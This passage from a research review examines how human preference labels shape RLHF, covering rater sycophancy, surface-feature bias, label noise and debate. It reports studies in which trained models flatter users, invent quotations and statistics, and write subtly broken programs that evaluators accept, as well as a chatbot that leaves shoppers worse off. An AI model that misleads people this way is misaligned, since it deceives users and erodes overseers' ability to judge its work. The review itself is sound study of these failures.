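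The gap varied with how the user asked. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had the grader judge how open each user was to criticism. Users with low openness wanted validation, sounded defensive or treated the matter as settled. In Chatbot Arena, the gap on valid claims was 21.8 points for these users and 13.4 points for those who invited criticism. When users made an invalid claim but invited criticism, the gap was −3.5, so voters showed no preference for agreement and perhaps slightly preferred being challenged. People may be rewarding the kind of reply they asked for. Stakes, meaning how much harm wrong agreement or pushback could do, had no consistent effect. From low to high stakes, the gap rose from 7.8 to 16.3 points in Chatbot Arena and fell from 12.5 to 2.9 in HH-RLHF.

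Instructions and rater pools may explain some of what remains. HH-RLHF's crowdworkers were told to choose the more helpful reply and to reward only honest ones. Anyone who visits Chatbot Arena can vote, and voters may simply pick the answer they like. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that people working on Community Alignment, a project about values, may have judged replies with values more explicitly in mind. That is plausible because the wording of a question can matter a lot, but the researchers did not vary the instructions or give the same pairs to different pools. The three projects also used different models and prompts, so any of these differences could be responsible.

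### Raters who wrote the prompt

Studies also differ in whether the raters wrote the prompts. Chatbot Arena's voters judge replies to their own messages. Bai and colleagues report that HH-RLHF's crowdworkers also wrote their own requests, although Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe them as choosing as if they had written the requests. In Sharma and colleagues' test of misconceptions, the raters were strangers to the user.

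Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, suggest that this matters. They define raters' bias on a prompt that contains a false belief by considering every pairing of an answer that agrees with the belief and an answer that corrects it:

bias = average of log [P(agreeing answer preferred) / P(correcting answer preferred)]

A positive value means that raters favour agreement. Because the formula averages log-odds, a few lopsided comparisons can outweigh many close ones. If an agreeing answer beats each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but beats a tenth, excellent correction only 1% of the time, the average is about −0.1, which indicates that raters favour correction even though they prefer the agreeing answer in nine of the ten comparisons. Bhattacharjee and colleagues' gap gives every comparison the same weight, so the two measures can lead to different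 conclusions.

Shapira and colleagues see two ways for raters to become biased towards answers that agree with the user. Raters may like an answer that sounds supportive or spares the user embarrassment, even if they don't share the user's false belief. Or they may hold that belief themselves and choose the answer that matches it, which Shapira and colleagues call *self-agreement*.

If much of the bias towards agreeing answers comes from raters preferring answers that match their own beliefs, labels from people who wrote the prompts should be the most biased. Suppose a fifth of people hold a certain false belief. When a prompt states that belief, raters who hold it choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time, and other raters choose it 25% of the time. Independent raters would then choose the agreeing answer in 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 36% of comparisons, so most of their labels would favour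 the correction. People who sincerely state the belief in their own prompts all hold it, so they would choose the agreeing answer 80% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that training on authors' labels produces more sycophantic reward models and assistants than training on independent raters' labels. Their experiments measure how existing reward models score answers that agree with the user and answers that correct the user, so they don't test this conjecture.

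The results from the three datasets do not settle whether the conjecture is right. Chatbot Arena's large gap on invalid moral claims fits it, but HH-RLHF's raters also wrote their own prompts, and their gap on such claims was only 3.4 points. One possible reason is that more of Chatbot Arena's voters may be asking for themselves, while a crowdworker paid to hold a conversation may describe a dilemma they don't have. Someone who doesn't hold the belief in their own prompt has no reason to favour an answer because it agrees with that belief.

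Sharma and colleagues' independent raters mostly preferred the truth, as the conjecture would also predict, but the experiment had no comparison group of raters who had written the prompts themselves. The raters chose the truth less often at higher difficulty, but the cause is unclear. They may have favoured answers that matched their own beliefs, since more of them probably held the more plausible misconceptions, or they may have found the false arguments harder to see through.

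A more informative experiment would ask raters what they believe before showing them any answers. Three groups would then judge the same pairs of answers: users who wrote a message expressing a false belief, strangers who share that belief, and strangers who don't. Comparing the two groups of strangers would measure how much raters favour answers that agree with their own beliefs. Comparing the users with the strangers who share their belief would show whether people judge answers to their own messages differently, for example because they want to save face.

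Researchers could run a rougher check on existing data. They could compute the agreement gap for the 720 HH-RLHF pairs that Dsouza and Kovatchev's students relabelled, first from the original labels and then from the students' labels, and see whether it shrinks. With so few pairs, only a large change would be detectable, and the students differed from the original crowdworkers in other ways.

Even if the conjecture is right, independent raters have a disadvantage, because the person who asked a question usually knows best what they needed. A developer could let people rate the replies to their own prompts when the best reply depends on what they need, as with a recipe or a letter, and send prompts that contain a doubtful claim to other raters.

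## How confident, polished or misleading answers win approval

An answer can win undeserved approval without agreeing with the user. Raters see at once how long an answer is, how neat it looks and how sure it sounds, but checking whether it is true can take minutes or require knowledge they don't have. Some raters judge the answer by these surface features instead of checking it. Others read the argument and find it convincing even though it is wrong. If many raters make the same mistake, their labels are biased in the same direction.

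### Length, layout and tone

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) gave crowdworkers 900 news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, most of them written by language models. One group scored each text from 1 to 5 by their own standards. Another group marked whether it contained any of ten faults, such as repetition, a factual error or a refusal to answer. The researchers estimated how much each fault lowered the score. Refusals lowered it the most, far more than factual errors or statements that misreported the request.

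Raters may have cared more about facts than this estimate suggests. It relied on faults that other crowdworkers had spotted, so if they missed many factual errors, the estimated penalty would be too small. These crowdworkers agreed less about factual errors than about any other fault (0.64 on a scale that corrects for chance, compared with 0.94 for refusals).

First impressions also seem to affect how people judge facts. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers a text that a model had written for a different request. Such texts are irrelevant but no more likely to be false. The crowdworkers still marked them as factually wrong more often, even though they had been told to judge facts in absolute terms.

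In a second experiment, Hosking and colleagues gave the models hidden instructions to write either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or in a cautious and uncertain way. The researchers checked 300 of the texts for the same faults as the crowdworkers and compared the results. The crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the text was assertive. In cautious texts, they reported more factual errors than usual, while the researchers found fewer, apparently because these texts were shorter and made fewer claims. The researchers acknowledge that their own checks aren't an independent benchmark, because they had proposed the hypothesis.

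Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality were strongly correlated (0.68). That alone does not show that raters rewarded tone, since a model may sound more assertive when it has a good answer. Complex language also went with higher quality scores (0.53), and the more complex texts contained fewer factual errors. So it is sometimes reasonable for raters to use a surface feature as a guide to quality.

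### Surface features in reward models and rankings

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers so that they could separate a feature from the qualities that usually come with it. The model first exaggerated one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness). It then rewrote the result to remove the exaggeration, so that both versions showed the effects of rewriting and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority choice with the scores of four reward models.

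People and reward models agreed most often on lists. Both nearly always preferred lists, and their choices differed in only about 15% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, their choices differed in more than half of the pairs, because the reward models favoured the version with more of either far more often than people did. Averaged over all five features, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and clearly positively with the reward models' choices (+0.36).

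Similar overall rates can hide disagreement about individual answers. People chose the flattering version about half the time, and the reward models did so nearly as often, but their choices differed on 40.6% of the pairs. Random choices would have differed on 50%.

Training on accurate labels may have led the reward models to favor jargon. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 examples from the models' training data. When only one answer contained jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time, and when only one used a list, it was preferred 65.5% of the time. In ordinary data, an answer with technical terms may also be better informed. A rater who chooses it for its content produces the same label as one who is impressed by the vocabulary, and a reward model trained on either label may learn to reward the vocabulary.

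These results don't rule out that raters favour jargon or padding. The rewrites were crude, at least in the published examples. One turned a plain sentence about exercise into a claim about "hemodynamic homeostasis", and a rater who rejects that might still favour a milder version. The questions were also all in English, and each called for a single reply.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then retrained the reward models on extra pairs in which the exaggerated answer always lost. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, but their disagreement on flattery rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The models had already chosen flattering answers slightly less often than people did, and retraining made them choose those answers even less often.

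Public rankings have a related problem, because voters on Chatbot Arena see each answer's style and substance together. In 2024, the organisation behind the site published a post on separating them, called *Does style matter?* One can do this by adding a style term to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B) + w × d)

Here d is the difference between the two answers in some measurable feature, such as length, and w is the weight voters give it. Suppose one model beats another in 60% of votes, which corresponds to a score gap of 0.41. If the extra length of its answers contributes 0.30 to that gap, the adjusted gap is 0.11, and the model would win only about 53% of votes between answers of equal length.

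Placing answers randomly on the left or right of the screen cancels out a bias towards the left, but not a preference for longer answers. Rankings can be adjusted for length, but if voters prefer longer answers because they contain more useful information, the adjustment removes some real quality from the ranking. It also covers only features that someone has thought to measure, and an assertive tone is harder to count than words or bullet points.

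### Wrong answers that got past careful raters

Surface features can sway a rater who doesn't look closely. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested people who could check an answer and were paid more for judging it correctly. It compared how well they judged answers from two small language models before and after reinforcement learning.

In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a program to solve a problem, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. They could run the program and write their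 own tests.

The researchers trained two versions of the reading model, one using a reward model that learned from people's judgements of similar arguments and the other using a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgements to train a reward model for programming, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated their evaluators, who wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot study.

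| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Evaluators' error rate, before and after training | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before and after training | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Training barely changed how often the models were right. The last row covers only the questions a model got wrong both before and after training, so the increase isn't due to a change in which questions it failed.

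The first two rows show which answers got the extra approval. Evaluators' error rate falls when they approve a right answer and rises when they approve a wrong one. In programming, approval and the error rate rose by almost the same amount, so nearly all the extra approvals went to programs that did not work. With the task-specific reward, the error rate rose by 15.6 points but approval rose by only 6.0. If the model was right equally often before and after training, evaluators must have accepted about 11 more wrong answers and about 5 fewer right ones per 100 judged.

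Evaluators used the full three minutes in the reading task both before and after the model was trained. In programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so laziness does not explain these results. Error rates rose for between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the version, so the results were not due to a few gullible people. The programming result is the least certain, since it comes from ten students and only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.049).

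Wen and colleagues read the outputs to see what training had changed. Before training, the reading model's arguments for wrong answers were often easy to dismiss. One started by defending answer A and ended by defending answer B. After training, the arguments were more consistent and contained more convincing fabrications. In a question about free access to research journals, the trained model supported a wrong answer with invented quotations full of economic statistics, and an evaluator agreed because of the "statement and statistics". The trained model's programs had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on tests rather than reading the code. Some wrong programs passed all of the three to five tests an evaluator wrote. One such program passed 26.8% of the full set of tests for its problem, while the untrained model's program passed 58.3%, but its errors were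 easier to spot.

### How much of this survives criticism

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code behind these experiments. They argue that major bugs made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit, and that these bugs may account for a significant part of the findings. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment and reran it, they found no evidence for the original claims. They published the critique with a response from the original researchers.

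One of their objections concerns the information available to the task-specific reward model when it learned to judge answers about a passage. If a reward model lacks the information that separates a right answer from a wrong one, it can only learn which arguments sound convincing. Training a language model against it will then produce convincing arguments, however good the human labels are.

The critique weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models more misleading, but it has less bearing on what people can detect. Regardless of how the trained models were produced, evaluators who had the passage or program in front of them accepted far more of those models' wrong answers than of the untrained models'. How often normal training produces such answers remains uncertain.

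### Selection without intent

Raters can only penalise the errors they notice, so wrong answers with hidden errors receive more approval than those with obvious ones. Training then makes the approved answers more common. Nobody asked the models to deceive anyone, and they need not have wanted to for this to happen.

Training on rater approval can make a model's wrong answers more convincing without making the model more accurate. Suppose a model cannot solve a certain kind of problem, and half of its wrong answers contain an obvious error while half contain a subtle one. Raters accept 20% of the answers with obvious errors and 70% of those with subtle errors, or 45% overall. If training then makes each kind more or less common in proportion to how often raters accept it, the ratio of obvious to subtle errors moves from 1:1 to 2:7, and raters accept 59% of the wrong answers. After another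 round of the same size, the ratio is 4:49 and they accept 66%, even though they are as careful as before.

Raters would approve of right answers too, so training also favours them where the model can find them. The danger is greatest on problems that the model can't solve but can easily argue about. In a further experiment that fits this account, Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness instead of approval. The models improved at the tasks, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

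### Ratings before and after the consequences

Sometimes a rater could not find the error even with unlimited time to check, because the evidence only becomes available after the rating. Someone who asks a chatbot which television to buy can immediately judge whether the advice is clear and pleasant, but cannot tell whether it is accurate until they have the television at home.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, describe the difference in terms of what the rater believes. In simplified form:

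immediate rating = expected benefit, given what the rater believes after reading the answer

hindsight rating = benefit, given what turned out to be true

A chatbot can raise the immediate rating just by making the rater more optimistic, but it has to lead them to a better decision to raise the hindsight rating.

An experiment tested this with 200 people in a simulated shop. Each person had a requirement, such as 8K resolution, but could not see the products' features and had to ask a chatbot about them. Half used a chatbot trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on feedback given after the outcome was known. Participants rated the chatbot after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

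The researchers also scored the quality of each decision. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,000 when the cheapest suitable television cost $800 scored 0.8.

| | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
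| Rating before the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average quality of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Before the outcome, people rated the two chatbots almost the same. But the one trained on immediate feedback left them worse off, on average, than if they had bought nothing. For that chatbot, immediate ratings did not correlate significantly with the quality of the decision.

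The experiment is good evidence that people's immediate ratings can miss a serious fault, but not that human labels caused it, because Liang and colleagues trained both chatbots on the choices of a language model simulating a rater. During training on immediate feedback, the simulated rater's satisfaction rose while the true quality of its decisions fell.

Having raters wait for the outcome removes errors caused by false expectations, but it can introduce errors caused by chance. In medicine or investment, good advice can turn out badly through bad luck, and a rater who knows the outcome may mark it down. This problem doesn't arise in the shop example because a product either had 8K resolution or did not, so a disappointed buyer could fairly blame a chatbot that had claimed it did.

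### How persuasive current models are

Both Wen and colleagues and Liang and colleagues trained small models, with seven or eight billion parameters. Larger and more recent models argue much better. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared models including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 with human persuaders in text conversations about British policy. People rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, talked to a person or an AI model for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again.

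The AI models shifted opinions by 8.2 points more than ordinary people did and by 4.6 points more than elite debaters, who included four world champions. In another experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated topic, talking to an AI model raised the average donation by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about 7 pence. These experiments measured changes in belief and behaviour, not preference labelling. Nobody asked participants to find errors or choose the better of two answers, and many of the policies have no right answer.

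Participants seemed almost unable to tell when the persuader was inaccurate. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with the participant's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with the feeling of having learned a lot. A rater who scores an answer on how informative it seems is reporting something close to that feeling.

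Much of the AI models' advantage came from how much they wrote. Their messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while elite debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When the researchers limited AI messages to human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. The AI models' 4.1-point advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared, and participants rated the AI's arguments about 12 points weaker on a 100-point scale. Longer answers may therefore win approval partly because they contain more claims, not only because they look thorough.

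The AI models' effect also faded over time, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again five to ten months later. Raters usually label an answer just after reading it, when its effect on them is likely to be strongest.

### When persuasion helps people find the truth

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found a setting in which persuasive arguments did not mislead people, which suggests that more capable models need not make human labels worse. They used the same collection of reading questions as Wen and colleagues, but the human judges could not see the story and had to rely on AI models that had read it.

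In the debate version, two AI models argued for different answers, and each could attack the other's case. In the single-adviser version, one AI model argued for an answer that was right half the time. The AI models could quote from the story, and software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text. Each version had a total limit of 900 words, so debate did not give judges more to read.

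Judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate and 78% of the time with a single adviser. They were right 60% of the time when they saw only the question and the two answers. Judges were no more or less accurate when they could question the debaters.

Khan and colleagues then varied how persuasive the AI models were, mostly by generating several versions of each argument and keeping the one another model rated most persuasive. Greater persuasiveness made judges more accurate when models debated, but less accurate when a single model advised them. The judges here were AI models, so whether people respond the same way is untested, although human judges did well with the most persuasive debaters.

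Optimising debaters to be more persuasive can help the side arguing for the truth win more often, even if the other side also becomes more persuasive. Khan and colleagues rated debaters with the Elo formula from chess, in which a debater rated g points above its opponent wins with probability 1 / (1 + 10^(−g/400)). Suppose the two sides start level, and optimisation then adds 300 points to the debater arguing for the truth and 200 to the one arguing for the falsehood. The first debater now leads by 100 points and wins 64% of debates instead of 50%.

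When a single adviser argues for an answer, a judge can only accept or reject it. Suppose judges accept 80% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones, and a more persuasive adviser raises those figures to 85% and 60%. If half of the answers are right, the judges' accuracy falls from 70% to 62.5%. In one set of experiments, advisers' ability to argue for right answers grew faster than their ability to argue for wrong ones only when advisers argued for opposing answers.

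### What separates these cases

The experiments differ in too many ways for a direct comparison, but some of them varied one condition at a time.

Showing judges an opposing argument is the remedy with the best evidence. Khan and colleagues found that adding an opponent improved human judges' accuracy by about 10 percentage points, with the word limit and quotation tool unchanged. Without an opponent, judges had to think of the right challenge themselves. When a single adviser misled them, it was most often because they had failed to draw out the quotations that would have exposed the adviser. When judges reached the wrong verdict after a debate, the most common cause was a weak argument for the right answer.

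Giving the judge trustworthy evidence probably matters just as much. Khan and colleagues say that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was correct, and a judge who hadn't read the original couldn't tell. Having the evidence isn't enough if there is too much to search. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had the whole passage and still did worse than Khan and colleagues' judges, who saw only selected quotations. The two studies used different questions, models and evaluators, so the size of that gap means little.

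Giving people more time should help, but none of these experiments tested the effect of time alone. Hackenburg and colleagues slowed the AI models down and shortened their messages at the same time, so the benefit could have come from having longer to think or from having fewer claims to think about. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, the judgements behind the task-specific reward had no time limit, and the model trained on them still misled people, though this could be because of the fault that Chandna and colleagues found in that experiment.

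The evidence that expertise helps raters is similarly thin. The researchers in the 2023 study caught factual errors that crowdworkers missed, but they knew what they were looking for. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study were competent but still accepted nearly half of the trained model's wrong programs. Expertise may help mainly when it is relevant to the error, for example when a rater knows which unusual input would break a program.

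Ordinary preference labelling lacks most of these protections. The rater sees two answers, but unlike in a debate, each responds only to the prompt and neither points out the other's mistakes. If both contain the same error, nothing on the screen draws attention to it. Even when one answer is right, its advantage depends on whether it explains why the other is wrong. This would fit Sharma and colleagues' finding that a reward model scored corrections higher when they explained the mistake.

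## What random inconsistency does to the reward model

Persuasive wrong answers bias raters in the same direction, whereas misclicks and lapses of attention add only random inconsistency. How much these random errors harm the reward model depends on how often they happen, which pairs they affect and how the developer spends the labelling budget.

### The order survives but the gaps shrink

Suppose a share p of raters prefer answer A to answer B, and a share e of all labels then flip at random, whatever the pair. A label favours A if the rater preferred A and the label did not flip, or if the rater preferred B and it did:

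observed share for A = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p

If each label has a 20% chance of being flipped (e = 0.2), a 90% preference appears in the data as 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 74%. The Bradley–Terry model calculates the score gap as the log of the odds, so the gap falls from log(0.90/0.10) = 2.20 to log(0.74/0.26) = 1.05.

The order of the two answers survives. Subtracting one half from each side of the formula gives

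observed share − ½ = (1 − 2e)(p − ½)

As long as e is below ½, most labels still favour the answer that most raters prefer. At e = ½, every pair looks like a tie.

| True preference | Observed with 20% flips | Score gap without and with flips | Information left per label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 → 0.24 | 35% |
| 75% | 65% | 1.10 → 0.62 | 30% |
| 90% | 74% | 2.20 → 1.05 | 17% |
| 99% | 79% | 4.60 → 1.35 | 2% |

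If 20% of labels are flipped at random, no answer can win more than 80% of them, so large score gaps shrink the most. This can reverse the order of two answers that raters never compared directly. Suppose A's true score is 4.6 above C's, B's is 2 above D's, and D's is 2 above C's, so A is 0.6 better than B. With the flips, comparing A with C gives a gap of 1.35. Comparing B with D and D with C gives gaps of about 0.99 each, or 1.97 in total, so B now appears 0.6 better than A.

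The last column of the table shows how much one label still reveals about the size of the gap. Statisticians measure this with Fisher information, and the share that remains after flips is

(1 − 2e)² × p(1 − p) / [q(1 − q)], where q is the observed share

When raters are almost evenly divided, p(1 − p) and q(1 − q) are both about a quarter, so the share is roughly (1 − 2e)², or 36%. A developer would then need 2.8 times as many labels to measure the gap equally well. This approximation understates the number of labels needed when preferences are strong. If 90% of raters prefer A, the developer would need about six times as many, because estimating the size of the gap depends on the rare votes for B, and most of those are now errors. Of the 26% of labels that favour B, 18 points come from flips and only 8 from raters who preferred B.

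The three-day retest suggested a flip rate of about 20%, but that is probably too high to use as e. It includes flips by raters wavering between two close answers, which p already accounts for. Here, e covers only errors that would be just as likely when one answer is good and the other is bad.

### Another label or another pair

If each pair has a right answer and raters independently err 20% of the time, the majority vote of three raters is wrong on 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4% of pairs. With five raters, it is wrong on 5.8%.

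A labelling budget is usually better spent on new pairs than on labelling each pair three times. Suppose a developer can afford 3,000 labels and the flip rate is 20%. By the (1 − 2e)² approximation, 3,000 pairs with one label each are equivalent to 3,000 × 0.36 = 1,080 error-free labels. If the developer instead labels 1,000 pairs three times each and takes the majority, the flip rate falls to 10.4%, but the 1,000 majority labels are equivalent to only 1,000 × 0.63, or about 630, error-free labels. New pairs also cover more kinds of prompt and answer.

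Relabelling makes more sense when pairs are expensive to prepare. By the same approximation, three labels per pair are better than one if preparing a pair costs more than about 1.7 times as much as a label. If 40% of labels are flipped, that threshold falls to about 0.7 times the cost of a label. A pair of machine-written answers to an existing prompt costs very little, but a prompt that a specialist has to write may well cost more than the threshold.

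A developer who takes the majority of three labels can also save labels by skipping the third when the first two match, since it can't change the result. With 20% errors, this uses an average of 2.32 labels per pair. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) tested a more elaborate version in simulated image labelling, where labelling continued until a statistical model's confidence reached a set threshold. This method labelled about 23% to 50% more images on the same budget than always taking the majority of five labels.

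The labeling budget matters too. *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (2024) compared accurate labels at $1 each with weak ones at $0.10 on five classification tasks. With budgets up to $64, buying only weak labels worked best, since $64 buys too few accurate ones to train on. Between $256 and $1,024 a mixture worked best, and above $1,024 buying only accurate labels did.

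More pairs do not always help a reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which presents a family of reward models, reports almost no improvement from adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a smaller starting set. Adding checked pairs improved performance steadily. But checking can also remove shared errors and unsuitable pairs, so this result doesn't show how much the random flips mattered.

A developer who decides to label new pairs must also choose which ones. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024) found that labeling pairs whose two responses had close predicted scores worked better. But the labels came from a simulated rater, and people probably make more errors on close pairs, which would reduce the advantage.

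The case for relabelling is strongest for test pairs, because the flip formula also applies to measured accuracy. A reward model that picks the better answer 90% of the time will match only 74% of test labels if 20% of them have flipped. Improving the model's true accuracy to 95% would raise its measured accuracy by just three points.

### Training on deliberately flipped labels

Wu tested how reversed labels affect two reward models, DeBERTa with 86 million parameters and Gemma 2 with 2 billion. Wu trained several copies of each on HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs with 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the labels reversed at random, then tested them on 8,552 other pairs with their original labels.

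The average margin between the chosen and rejected answers' scores halved when 16.3% of labels were flipped for DeBERTa and 32.6% for Gemma. Accuracy, the share of test pairs in which the chosen answer scored higher, fell much less, by 0.9 points at 10% flips, 2.5 at 20% and 4.5 at 30%. At 50%, it fell by 17.4 points and was no better than chance. This pattern is roughly what the formula predicts, since accuracy depends only on the order of the scores.

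Gemma's 32.6% is less certain than it looks because Wu tested no flip rates between 30% and 50%, and the figure comes from a curve fitted across that interval. If a reward model matched the observed shares exactly, its margin would halve by the time 25% of labels were flipped, if not earlier. Gemma probably did not match them exactly after a single pass through the data.

Small changes in accuracy can also hide larger changes in the model's choices. When 10% of the labels were flipped, the reward model chose a different answer than the model trained on the original labels did in 11% of test pairs. About 6% of pairs went from right to wrong and 5% from wrong to right, so the effects on accuracy mostly cancelled out. Some of these changes may reflect ordinary variation between training runs.

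Wu estimates that 10% to 15% of the labels were already wrong before any were flipped. Some flips corrected existing errors, so the total error rate is slightly less than the sum of the original error rate and the flip rate. If 15% were wrong originally, the margins halved at total error rates of about 26% and 38%.

In another test, Wu reversed every label in a selected 30% of pairs. Reversing the pairs with the largest margins left the reward signal largely intact, but reversing the closest pairs almost destroyed it in both models. Reversing the closest pairs changed DeBERTa's choice on 40% of test pairs, compared with 20% when the same number of labels were reversed at random. Wu suggests that much of what a reward model learns comes from close pairs.

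Random inconsistency on close pairs should do less damage than Wu's reversed labels, because a rater with no preference picks each answer half the time. Wu reversed all the labels in the group, which gave the models consistent evidence for the wrong answers.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports almost the opposite result. Training on the 20% of pairs with the weakest estimated preferences made its reward model worse, and reversing their labels improved it. Both results are possible if most of the labels in that 20% were wrong, while most of the labels Wu reversed had been right.

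In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) randomly flipped labels in four datasets and used them to train reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters. They conclude that performance holds up until 30% to 40% of labels are flipped. With 30% flipped, the models kept 78.9% to 95.4% of their best accuracy.

Those percentages make the models look more robust than they are, because guessing already gives 50% accuracy. If a model's best accuracy was 70% and it kept 90% of that, it would fall to 63% and lose about a third of its advantage over guessing. If it kept 78.9%, the lowest figure, it would fall to 55%.

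Shen and colleagues also found that predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as more labels were flipped. This improved calibration on the UltraFeedback dataset, where the average difference between predicted and observed frequencies fell from 18.3 points to 8.6 with 30% of labels flipped, presumably because the original model had been overconfident.

### Effects on the trained language model

Smaller score gaps give the language model less reason to change its answers, because RLHF also penalises it for moving away from its starting point. In the theoretical optimum,

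odds of giving A rather than B = starting odds × exp[(r(A) − r(B)) / β]

where β is the strength of the penalty. If A and B start out equally likely and β is 1, a gap of 2.20 leads the trained model to prefer A 90% of the time. If flips reduce the gap to 1.05, it prefers A only 74% of the time. Lowering β to 0.48 would restore the 90%, but no single β can repair every gap, because large gaps shrink more than small ones.

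Wu used each reward model to pick the best of 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, rather than to train a language model. The reward model trained on the original labels then scored the selected answers. Selecting with that same model raised the average score by 0.335, while selecting with a model trained with 50% of the labels flipped barely raised it.

The first figure is probably inflated, because the same reward model chose the answers and judged them. It was also trained on HH-RLHF's imperfect labels, so a high score from it doesn't prove that an answer was good. Wu notes that even the reward model trained on 50% flips gave its chosen answers higher scores when it had more answers to choose from. But random scores would also rise this way, since the highest of 64 numbers is usually higher than the highest of two.

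Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, avoided existing errors by treating a large reward model's scores as the truth. They generated labels from those scores and flipped some of them. They then trained a smaller language model for summarisation and dialogue using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. Finally, they used the large reward model to compare the trained model's answers with its earlier ones.

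Below 30% flips, each 10-point increase in flips lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. The (1 − 2e)² approximation helps explain the difference. Going from 10% to 20% flips multiplies the number of labels needed by 1.8, while going from 40% to 45% multiplies it by four. At 45%, the trained model still won more than half the comparisons with its earlier self, but at 50%, training made it worse.

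Gao and colleagues flipped labels in three ways: evenly across all pairs, mostly on close pairs, and through random errors in the answers' scores. All three did similar harm at the same overall rate. This is further evidence that the damage in Wu's targeted test came from reversing every label in the group, not just from affecting close pairs. Strengthening the penalty for moving away from the starting model did not generally help, but discarding low-confidence pairs helped with some kinds of flips.

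### Correcting the loss

If a developer knows the flip rate, they can adjust the training loss to allow for it. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do this for DPO and show that the same correction works for reward models. Write L(A) for the ordinary loss when a label favours A, −log σ(r(A) − r(B)), and L(B) for the loss when it favours B. If the recorded label favours A, the corrected loss is

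[(1 − e) × L(A) − e × L(B)] / (1 − 2e)

If the recorded label favours B, L(A) and L(B) swap places. The correction subtracts what flipped labels would contribute on average. Suppose the rater really preferred A. The record favours A with probability 1 − e and B with probability e, so the average corrected loss is

[(1 − e)² − e²] × L(A) / (1 − 2e) + [e(1 − e) − e(1 − e)] × L(B) / (1 − 2e)

The second term is zero, and (1 − e)² − e² equals 1 − 2e, so the average is exactly L(A), the loss without flips.

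In the earlier example with scores of 1.5 and 0.5, L(A) was 0.31 and L(B) was 1.31. With e = 0.2, the corrected loss is −0.02 when the recorded preference is A and 1.65 when a flip changes it to B. Their average, weighted by 0.8 and 0.2, is 0.31, the same as L(A).

The correction restores the right gap on average but doesn't recover the lost information. For the same theoretical guarantee, Chowdhury and colleagues' method requires roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels, which is 25 times as many when 40% of labels are flipped. The corrected loss also gives every label more weight, including the flipped ones. In ordinary training, a label's effect shrinks as the model's prediction moves toward it. With the correction and e = 0.2, its effect never falls below a third of the maximum in ordinary training, even if the label is wrong.

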